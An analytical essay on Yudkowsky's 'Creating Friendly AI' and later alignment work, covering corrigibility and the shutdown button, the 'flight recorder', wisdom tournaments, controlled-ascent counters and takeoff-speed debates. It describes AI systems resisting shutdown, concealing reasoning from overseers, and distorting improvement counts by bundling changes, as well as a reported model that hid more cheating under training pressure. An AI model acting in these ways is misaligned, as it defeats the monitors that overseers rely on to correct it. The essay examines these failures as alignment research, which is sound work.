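*Corrigibility* (2015), which Yudkowsky co-wrote with Soares, Fallenstein and others, offers much less hope for uncertainty as a remedy. It defines a corrigible AI as one that tolerates or helps attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. The AI must also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and preserve all these behaviours in any new agent it builds or becomes.

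They accept that an AI uncertain about its goals may change its apparent preferences as it learns, but they object that it will still resist correction of the rule by which it learns. In their deliberately simple example, programmers tell an AI to maximize the internal satisfaction of all humans and assume that they can stop it by expressing dissatisfaction. The AI tries to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it resists being turned off once it starts drugging them.

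This closely resembles the brain-rewiring conversation in CFAI, so Yudkowsky had seen the danger in 2001. His answer then was causal validity semantics, which lets the AI doubt the learning rule as well as the goals. Soares and colleagues also wanted a system that understands it may be flawed, but thought nobody was close to formalizing one. By the standard of their paper, CFAI describes the right attitude but doesn't show how to build it.

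They also reject penalties for deception, since an AI with a motive to deceive would search for methods that the penalty's definition of "deception" does not cover. They aim for an AI without that motive, which was also CFAI's goal.

Most of the paper is about a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should maximize a normal utility function, *U*<sub>N</sub>, unless somebody presses the button, and then a shutdown function, *U*<sub>S</sub>. If shutting down is worth too little, the agent will try to prevent the press. If it is worth too much, the agent will try to cause the press, perhaps by doing deliberate harm. Stuart Armstrong's remedy, which according to LessWrong's *utility indifference* was the first technical proposal for any part of corrigibility, is to make the two cases equally valuable. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent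 receives *U*<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button and *U*<sub>S</sub> + *f* if somebody does. For each first action *a*, the correction is

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press; *a*].

The agent will now shut down when told to, and it won't give up anything just to change the chance that the button is pressed. But until the button is pressed, the agent behaves as if nobody will ever press it, and Soares and colleagues show that this has two bad effects.

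One effect is that the agent will not accept any inconvenience to keep its shutdown behaviour when it rewrites itself or builds something new. If it writes software for heavy machinery, it won't spend any extra effort on making the machines stop when the button is pressed. The other effect appears when the agent gets 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent rates building the arm at 10. It arranges its own shutdown to avoid counting the bad outcome. The paper suggests that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this second effect, but finds the agent's neglect of its successors harder to fix.

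That neglect would be fatal for a seed AI, which is a series of successors. The AI in CFAI, by contrast, would give something up to preserve a safeguard whenever *pB* exceeds (1 − *p*)*c*. Soares and colleagues conclude that the shutdown problem is "wide-open", and they do not settle how much a corrigible agent should be willing to sacrifice. The inequality is one possible answer, though it works only in an AI that already doubts itself in the right way.

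### Transparency and the flight recorder

Programmers can correct only the faults they can see. *Creating Friendly AI* therefore proposes giving the AI an "ethical injunction" never to try to conceal its actions or thinking from them. An ethical injunction is a rule that the AI follows even when an exception looks justified, because concluding that it should break the rule is itself a sign of error.

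The AI has to understand how the programmers correct it. What happens inside the AI affects what appears on their screen, and from this they infer its idea of Friendliness, compare it with their own better one, and make a change that brings the two closer. If the AI conceals anything, it disrupts a process that makes it Friendlier. An AI that understood this would also see that it should not disable the editing interface or present accurate data in a misleading format, and it would rebuild the safeguard against concealment if somebody deleted it.

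Concealing something from the programmers could occasionally be right, for instance if they had gone badly wrong and were about to damage the AI. But the AI might not be able to tell from its own reasoning whether it or the programmers had failed. Yudkowsky therefore has the present AI imagine a future version of itself, knowing only that this version believes concealment is justified. He judges that such an AI has more probably failed than found a real exception, and that its failure would be the worse of the two disasters. The present AI should then want a safeguard that blocks every attempt at concealment, including the rare justified one. A safeguard that blocked only what the future AI thought unjustified would miss most of the danger, because it would rely on the judgement that had gone wrong.

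Yudkowsky admitted that an AI that has abandoned Friendliness probably won't care about injunctions. They are mainly useful earlier, while the AI is still Friendly and can help build safeguards against what it might become. A mature AI whose Friendliness failed would probably pretend to be Friendly until it reached superintelligence, though it might instead try to bargain with the programmers.

The most thorough safeguard in CFAI is the "flight recorder". The AI runs on fully deterministic hardware, and a device that the AI cannot alter records every input, including each keystroke and code edit, to the nearest clock tick. The programmers can then reconstruct the AI's exact state at any moment, and they have unlimited time to look for the moment when it thought "I shall now obscure my intentions". That thought would stay hidden only if no analysis tool, existing or invented later, could detect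 it.

A full check takes as much computing as the AI has used since it began, so checking a three-year project might take another three years. Regular snapshots let the programmers check a shorter period, but humans must still write the analysis tools without the AI's help. Ideally, the recorder would run from the first moments of an organization's first AI. Yudkowsky did not expect the Singularity Institute to have the money for one at the start. He also thought that a recorder would reduce anxiety far more than risk.

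The less demanding alternative is the "poor man's flight recorder". The AI helps to build a subsystem that automatically summarizes its thoughts in human-readable form and writes the summaries to a record the AI cannot change. This works only if the AI's wish to hide something is visible at the summary's level of detail, a person using trusted tools would recognize it, and it is recorded before the AI can act on it.

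Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small experimental run in which training put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms related to cheating appeared 61 per cent less often in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Yudkowsky's recorder is meant to catch the moment when an AI decides to hide something, but training like this could make the record less accurate without any such decision.

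### Wisdom tournaments

These safeguards protect against failures that somebody has foreseen. Yudkowsky also wanted evidence that the AI could cope with a problem nobody had foreseen, especially one that overturned its whole philosophy. He wrote that his own philosophy had been overturned several times and that he had remained altruistic. An AI he built would be ready for the problems he had met, but he had solved them without advance warning. If the AI passes a test that its builders prepared it for, they learn little about how it would handle a surprise.

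In a "wisdom tournament", the AI works out what it would have done if a known problem had come as a surprise. If it would have failed, it looks for a change that would have let it succeed. It may not use hindsight, so the change must not contain more knowledge of the right answer than the programmer had when she solved the problem. The change must also be a method that the AI could plausibly have had at the time. For example, the AI might imagine meeting a problem that requires causal validity semantics when it had only shaper/anchor semantics. It would have to find a change within its earlier self's reach that would have led it to causal validity semantics, rather than adding those semantics directly.

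Yudkowsky drew the idea from human history. He suspected that people invented science because they reason badly, and that much of their moral philosophy began as a correction for selfishness. He wondered whether an AI that learned to overcome artificial errors would also resist natural ones. An AI could practise far more thoroughly than a person, because it could suppress its memory of a solution and solve the same problem many times. He thought people could trust an AI to act for them in the Singularity once it was visibly better than humans at handling philosophical upheavals.

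Tournaments of reasoning can begin early. The AI solves a problem, then solves it again with some of its abilities switched off. There is little danger because its goals stay unchanged. Tournaments of Friendliness are for mature AIs because they put the goals themselves under strain. The conditions might include unreliable simulated hardware, random changes to the software, false facts, false moral teaching, tempting cases in which the end seems to justify the means, and "an instinct to kill and destroy".

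Yudkowsky called the obvious way to do this, running an altered copy of the AI, "vastly unsafe". The copy might really be hostile, and a software sandbox would be only one small barrier. He admitted he was "not quite sure how to get around this problem". His best idea was a "shadowself", an imagined version of the AI whose thoughts exist alongside the real ones but carry a different label in the program. The AI sees everything the shadowself thinks, but the shadowself cannot see the AI's thoughts. The AI also keeps its normal reactions, so it should notice at once if the shadowself starts planning to escape or to influence it. Yudkowsky thought it would be safer still to imagine only part of a personality and to leave the shadowself ignorant of how the AI monitors it.

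He also wanted the AI to add two layers of protection. It would estimate how bad problems will get, then build one layer that can handle problems twice as bad and another for problems ten times as bad. It would treat the weaker layer as if it were the only one. If that layer ever failed, the stronger one should contain the damage, and the AI should give up wisdom tournaments, perhaps permanently. This is a sensible way to get an early warning, but both layers are based on the same estimate, so a danger the AI left out of it could get past both.

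If the AI predicts its behaviour from a description of itself, the prediction will leave out any fault that the description omits. For example, an AI that believes it always checks its assumptions will imagine itself checking them. It could discover a hidden fault by running its actual code under unusual conditions, but that brings back the danger of the altered copy. The shadowself is a compromise. To the extent that it uses the AI's real machinery, it may make mistakes that the AI would not have predicted.

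In a wisdom tournament, the AI must recognize its shadowself's mistakes using judgement that may have the same fault. A bias that makes the shadowself accept a bad moral argument could make the AI watching it accept the argument too. For the flight recorder, Yudkowsky would trust only analysis tools that the AI had never touched, but in a wisdom tournament he has the AI do the monitoring and build both layers of protection itself.

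## Stages of growth and the response to a sudden takeoff

An AI cannot hold a wisdom tournament, or even doubt its own supergoals, until it is fairly sophisticated, so the programmers have to decide what to build at each stage. A safeguard, like a lesson, has to come before the mistake it prevents, so Yudkowsky matched each of the three semantics to an ability that makes it necessary.

| Structure | The AI needs it once it can... | What must be in place by then |
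|---|---|---|
| External reference semantics | resist changes to its supergoals, or conceive that it should protect them | Supergoals held as probabilities, and a belief that the programmers usually know the right ones |
| Shaper/anchor semantics | make decisions that depend on what its idea of Friendliness refers to | At least the knowledge that shapers exist, and a full network of them before it makes real moral decisions |
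| Causal validity semantics | conceive of a philosophical crisis, if such a crisis would do harm | Knowledge of its own code and origins, and later the idea that its architecture could be wrong |

An AI with any real general intelligence needs all three, fully understood and tested. External reference semantics is the easiest to add early, and Yudkowsky thought programmers could do this in any existing system with explicitly stated goals.

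This works only if the programmers notice an ability before the AI uses it. The ability to think about protecting one's goals can evidently appear without warning, as it did in GLM-5.3, the model that Højmark and Newman studied.

### How far ahead to build

Yudkowsky asked less of companies than of his own institute. He recommended that a company that seriously believed its AI might one day surpass humans build structure "one step in advance" of when further growth would require it. For content, he recommended a "90/10" policy of implementing the tenth that provides nine-tenths of the benefit. He accepted that companies have limited time for such work and may not want a product with a very wary morality, such as a data-mining system that argues with the chief executive about whether layoffs are unFriendly.

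For a company, the most important requirement was that its system could be upgraded later. If all its goals derive from one explicit goal system, programmers can later turn some of them into independent drives, but the reverse is much harder.

The Singularity Institute was deliberately trying to build a seed AI, so it would aim for "supersaturated" Friendliness, which means as much structure and content as an AI can usefully represent at its level of intelligence. The Institute would work two or more steps ahead and attempt the last tenth of the functionality, which takes nine-tenths of the effort.

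Keeping Friendliness one step ahead of the AI's growth helps only if the AI takes longer to reach the next stage than programmers take to prepare for it. Yudkowsky conceded that a company doing only the minimum would have a lot of work to do if a hard takeoff began. His advice to companies therefore relies on gradual growth, although he also told designers, as a cautious assumption, not to count on it.

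### Eurisko and the atmosphere

CFAI uses the term "Singularity-safing" for preparing an AI for a takeoff that will probably not happen. By the time a hard takeoff is even remotely possible, the AI should know where to look for more information about Friendliness and should take no drastic action until things have settled down.

Yudkowsky counted even very small chances as "remotely possible". He thought Lenat took a tiny but real risk when he first switched on Eurisko, because nobody had run such a system before or yet knew that the AI methods of the time were a dead end. He compared this to the worry within the Manhattan Project that the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists allegedly put the chance at three in a million, and three of them, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, eventually wrote a paper with calculations to show that it was impossible. As far as Yudkowsky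 knew, nobody had regarded Eurisko as a risk, so the only safeguard was that a hard takeoff happened to be impossible.

The comparison is a reason to take the question seriously, but it doesn't provide a way to answer it. The physicists had equations for the reactions that worried them. Yudkowsky mentioned an analogy between a bomb's critical mass and the intelligence a seed AI would need, but he had no figure for how much intelligence that would be.

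Yudkowsky could promise little for a very primitive system. If superhuman thought emerged from one, its new goals might be unrelated to those the programmers had written. He still thought a Friendliness supergoal, external reference semantics and an automatic shutdown would together give such a system a "nonzero chance" of getting through a takeoff safely, and that any project should include them.

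### The Bayesian Boundary

With external reference semantics alone, an AI listens to its programmers only for the information they provide. In the earlier example, a programmer's approval raised the AI's confidence in an action from 90 to 99.86 per cent. An AI that was already certain she would approve would start at 99.86 per cent, and her approval would not change that. The Bayesian Boundary is the point at which nothing the programmers could say would change the AI's beliefs.

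Yudkowsky thought an AI could cross this threshold without being omniscient if it understood people in general and the programmers in particular, and could keep track of the few hundred or thousand interacting parts in a high-level description of a human mind. A Friendly AI past this point would still care what the programmers had to say. If they would have asked for something for valid reasons, it should do it without waiting to be asked.

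This requires a sound architecture. An AI with only external reference semantics might correctly predict that its programmers would call its goal system badly designed, but it could not turn that prediction into new code. The programmers therefore have to add causal validity semantics, and enough knowledge of shapers to support it, while they can still change the AI from outside.

Most injunctions also stop applying past the boundary, because they compensate for weaknesses the AI no longer has. A young AI might wrongly think it had reached this stage. Yudkowsky expected it to underestimate itself about as often as it overestimated itself, because it would lack the human bias towards overconfidence. A rule to wait until it was sure would cover the remaining risk with little downside.

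Yudkowsky later restated the difficulty as the "problem of fully updated deference". The article *updated deference* imagines an AI that considers three utility functions and believes that one of them is correct and that humans tend to act on it. The AI starts to optimize one of the three and sees its programmers approach the shutdown button. It infers that it chose wrongly and that humans would do better without it, so it lets them shut it down. But it could instead avoid the shutdown, keep watching people until it knows which function is correct, and then optimize that function itself. If the AI is a better optimizer than humans, this is better than deferring. An AI that foresees this may resist shutdown long before it has finished learning.

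The obvious repairs fail. If the AI believes that it can learn nothing from human behaviour, it has no reason to expect humans to act on the correct function either. If no evidence could resolve its uncertainty, it will optimize the average of the possibilities. For example, an AI unsure whether to make paperclips or staples would fill half the universe with each, which by its own standard would probably be better than anything humans might do.

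Full updating would be harmless if it led to the right values, but the AI may be considering only wrong ones. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is uncertain only about which colour that is.

In CFAI, the programmers can ask the AI to slow down at any time before it crosses the Bayesian Boundary. Under the later argument, they may have less time, because an AI that expects to cross may stop cooperating beforehand. The article suggests that a solution may require the AI to believe that its reasoning about values is flawed at every level, which resembles causal validity semantics. The article doesn't offer a working version.

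### Controlled ascent

A takeoff becomes possible once the AI has enough computing power and enough skill at rewriting its own code. Neither depends on how much the AI has learned about Friendliness, so a takeoff may become possible before the programmers are ready for it. Yudkowsky proposed that they then ask the AI to hold off while they catch up, which he called a "controlled ascent". The delay has to be temporary, because he doubted that any sensible goal system could justify a permanent delay, or a series of delays that were really due to a loss of nerve.

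In a primitive system, ordinary code can watch for a sudden takeoff. A counter adds one whenever the system creates or improves a rule of thumb, adjusts a setting successfully or makes a discovery. If the system normally makes 1,000 improvements a day, the simplest version alerts the programmers and shuts the system down when 50,000 occur within 24 hours. The program checks the total after every improvement, since a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour.

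A more useful version counts only improvements that nobody has validated. A programmer validates them by pressing a switch to confirm that the system still looked all right half an hour ago. Yudkowsky also preferred a graded response to an immediate shutdown, which he considered extreme and almost adversarial. The times below assume that nobody validates any improvements and that growth continues at a constant rate.

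| Unvalidated improvements | Response | At 1,000 a day | At 10,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Alert to the programmers | 10 days | 1 hour |
| 50,000 | The AI stops pursuing self-improvement | 50 days | 5 hours |
| 51,000 | Stasis, or save and shut down | 51 days | 5 hours 6 minutes |
| 51,050 | Emergency shutdown by separate code | 72 minutes later | 18 seconds later |

If the programmers take a two-week holiday and the system improves at its normal rate, it makes 14,000 improvements while they are away. They get an alert on the tenth day, but the system keeps running. It would stop before they returned only if it averaged about 3,600 improvements a day.

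At 10,000 improvements an hour, the programmers have four hours between the alert and the stop. If they are watching and see no reason to slow down, they can validate the improvements once an hour. Each validation excludes the most recent half-hour, so the count moves between 5,000 and 15,000, which triggers the alert every hour but never the stop. The extra 1,000 improvements allowed after the stop are for learning processes that continue automatically.

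A more mature AI would notice that something had switched off its self-improvement and might ask whether that was bad. Like any unexplained feature, the counter might be lost when the AI rewrites itself, so the programmers have to give the AI a reason to want the pause. A Friendly AI improves itself because it predicts that this will lead to future Friendliness. The programmers add that too much improvement without outside guidance may not lead to it.

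In Yudkowsky's example, passing 50,000 lowers the value the AI places on further long-term growth from +1000 to −100. The AI then stops anything it was doing only to achieve such growth and calls the programmers. If growth continues past 51,000, the value drops to −10,000 and the AI goes into stasis until the programmers arrive. Its earlier improvements keep their value, so it has no reason to undo them and return to infancy.

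The emergency shutdown at 51,050 does not have to be part of the AI's goals, and it may work better if the AI does not know about it. Yudkowsky allowed this only if the AI, discovering the shutdown later when it was wiser, would agree that it had earlier been fallible enough to need it.

Yudkowsky thought that an AI with external reference semantics and a belief in its own fallibility could accept the request to slow down before it fully understood why. Full understanding would probably require as much structure as the AI would need to survive an arbitrarily fast takeoff. Controlled ascent is therefore most useful for an AI that still has to trust its programmers' judgment on this point. He thought the programmers should also teach the AI that their guidance is too uncertain for it to simulate, so that it waits for them instead of acting on a guess at what they would say.

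### What a count leaves out

Yudkowsky called the programmed counter a makeshift safeguard, though he wanted it in every self-improving system. It would fail to detect a takeoff that came from better improvements rather than more of them, or an AI that reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements.

Suppose each improvement makes a system 0.01 per cent better and the gains compound. After 50,000 improvements, the system is about 148 times as good as it was at the start (1.0001<sup>50,000</sup>). It becomes about four times as good during the two-week holiday, when the counter only sends an alert. If each gain is 0.001 per cent, 50,000 improvements make the system only 1.65 times as good. The programmers can therefore tell little from the count about how far the system has come unless they also know the size of the gains, which could change abruptly in a takeoff.

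The AI might also distort the count of its own improvements. In Eurisko, a rule raised its own score by claiming credit for other rules' discoveries. A rule could similarly lower the improvement count by bundling a hundred changes into one. Yudkowsky expected a mature AI that valued guidance to find and report improvements the counter had missed. This helps against accidental errors, but not if the AI has stopped wanting guidance.

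### Regulation and the speed of takeoff

If a project found itself in a hard takeoff, Yudkowsky wanted it to call the Singularity Institute's planned adviser to other AI projects. He wanted the adviser to tell nobody else, including him, because he feared a worldwide panic. He also opposed regulation. He trusted that the brightest researchers would have the most advanced projects, and expected a committee to enforce whatever sounded most plausible, probably laws that an AI supposedly could not override. An inspector could check whether a project used external reference semantics, but not whether it had maintained unity of will.

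Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin thought this neglect of politics was a fundamental error. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) argued that corporations and governments would own the most powerful AIs and build their own values into them, such as profit or military power, and that only a strong public movement and government regulation could prevent this. He added that such organizations could interpret CFAI's undefined terms as they liked. CFAI's full account of Friendliness also required an AI to know most of humanity in depth, so only a superintelligence could apply it. Hibbard found no rigorous standard for the values that would guide an AI before it became superintelligent.

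Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that "CFAI is confessedly incomplete". He agreed that it was alarming not to have a finished theory, which would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the AI's sensory information and computations it could perform. In the meantime, he thought, a young AI should not be acting in the real world. He conceded almost nothing on politics. He thought the danger came from people who destroyed the world by accident, and that no guidelines could make a project safe if its researchers did not understand the problem well enough to have written them. He was concerned with AIs capable of a hard takeoff, and was willing to leave other powerful programs to ordinary politics.

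The argument continued under the same subject line for about three weeks. Hibbard denied assuming that there would be no takeoff. Ben Goertzel, whose message Hibbard quoted on 26 May, thought the main disagreement was about speed. Governments and reviewers would have time to act in a soft takeoff but not in a hard one. Goertzel expected something "semi-hard", which he did not find very reassuring. Hibbard expected years or even decades between the first intelligent machines and a very rapid rise, because hard technical problems would remain and good judgement takes long experience.

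Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the odds. In a draft of 29 May, Hibbard proposed requiring any learning machine above a certain computing speed, perhaps 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, to start with human happiness as its only reinforcement value. A trained program would recognize happiness from faces, voices and body language. The government would either build such machines itself or license private projects and place inspectors in their design teams.

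Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy this value with drugs, or with vast numbers of tiny mannequins, and would appear to work well until it had the power to make them. Hibbard answered that any intelligent mind would come to associate happiness with family, freedom and meaningful work, and said that he would not drug his wife to hear happiness in her voice. His own case is little evidence of how an AI would behave, however, because a person already has other values that rule out the drug. An AI could understand family life perfectly and still prefer the mannequins if they scored higher.

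Hibbard's forecast about ownership has held up better than his reinforcement value. Large companies now build the leading AI systems, and outside evaluators have begun working inside one of those companies, Anthropic, much as he proposed that inspectors should.

The dispute about speed continued. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, accepted that disaster would follow from the institute's premises but rejected those premises, one of which was that an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design would probably have a hard takeoff. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who are relaxed about the risk expect human-level AI soon but think it will transform the physical world slowly. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano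 thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause.

METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems, has provided some evidence about the early stages. It found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). This is far slower than a takeoff in hours, but it makes a wait of decades look unlikely.

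### A waiting period for companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different kind of controlled ascent that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He opposes a general pause but wants a legal speed limit on self-improvement. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to make future models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait.

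Forecasters expect the effect to be modest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project. The delay they found is short because research would continue with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

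Amodei's rule applies when capability rises, so it takes quality into account, which the counter does not, though someone must still decide which models are "significantly" better. Its weakness is that the wait ends on a fixed date unless the agency extends it, whereas in CFAI's scheme the AI remains stopped until the programmers have checked it.

The rule also constrains companies rather than the AI's goals. By Yudkowsky's argument, such a restriction can work while humans control how a model is used, but not once the model can get around it. But the rule comes close to the specific, enforceable regulation that he challenged Hibbard to name, because a court could check whether a company had waited.
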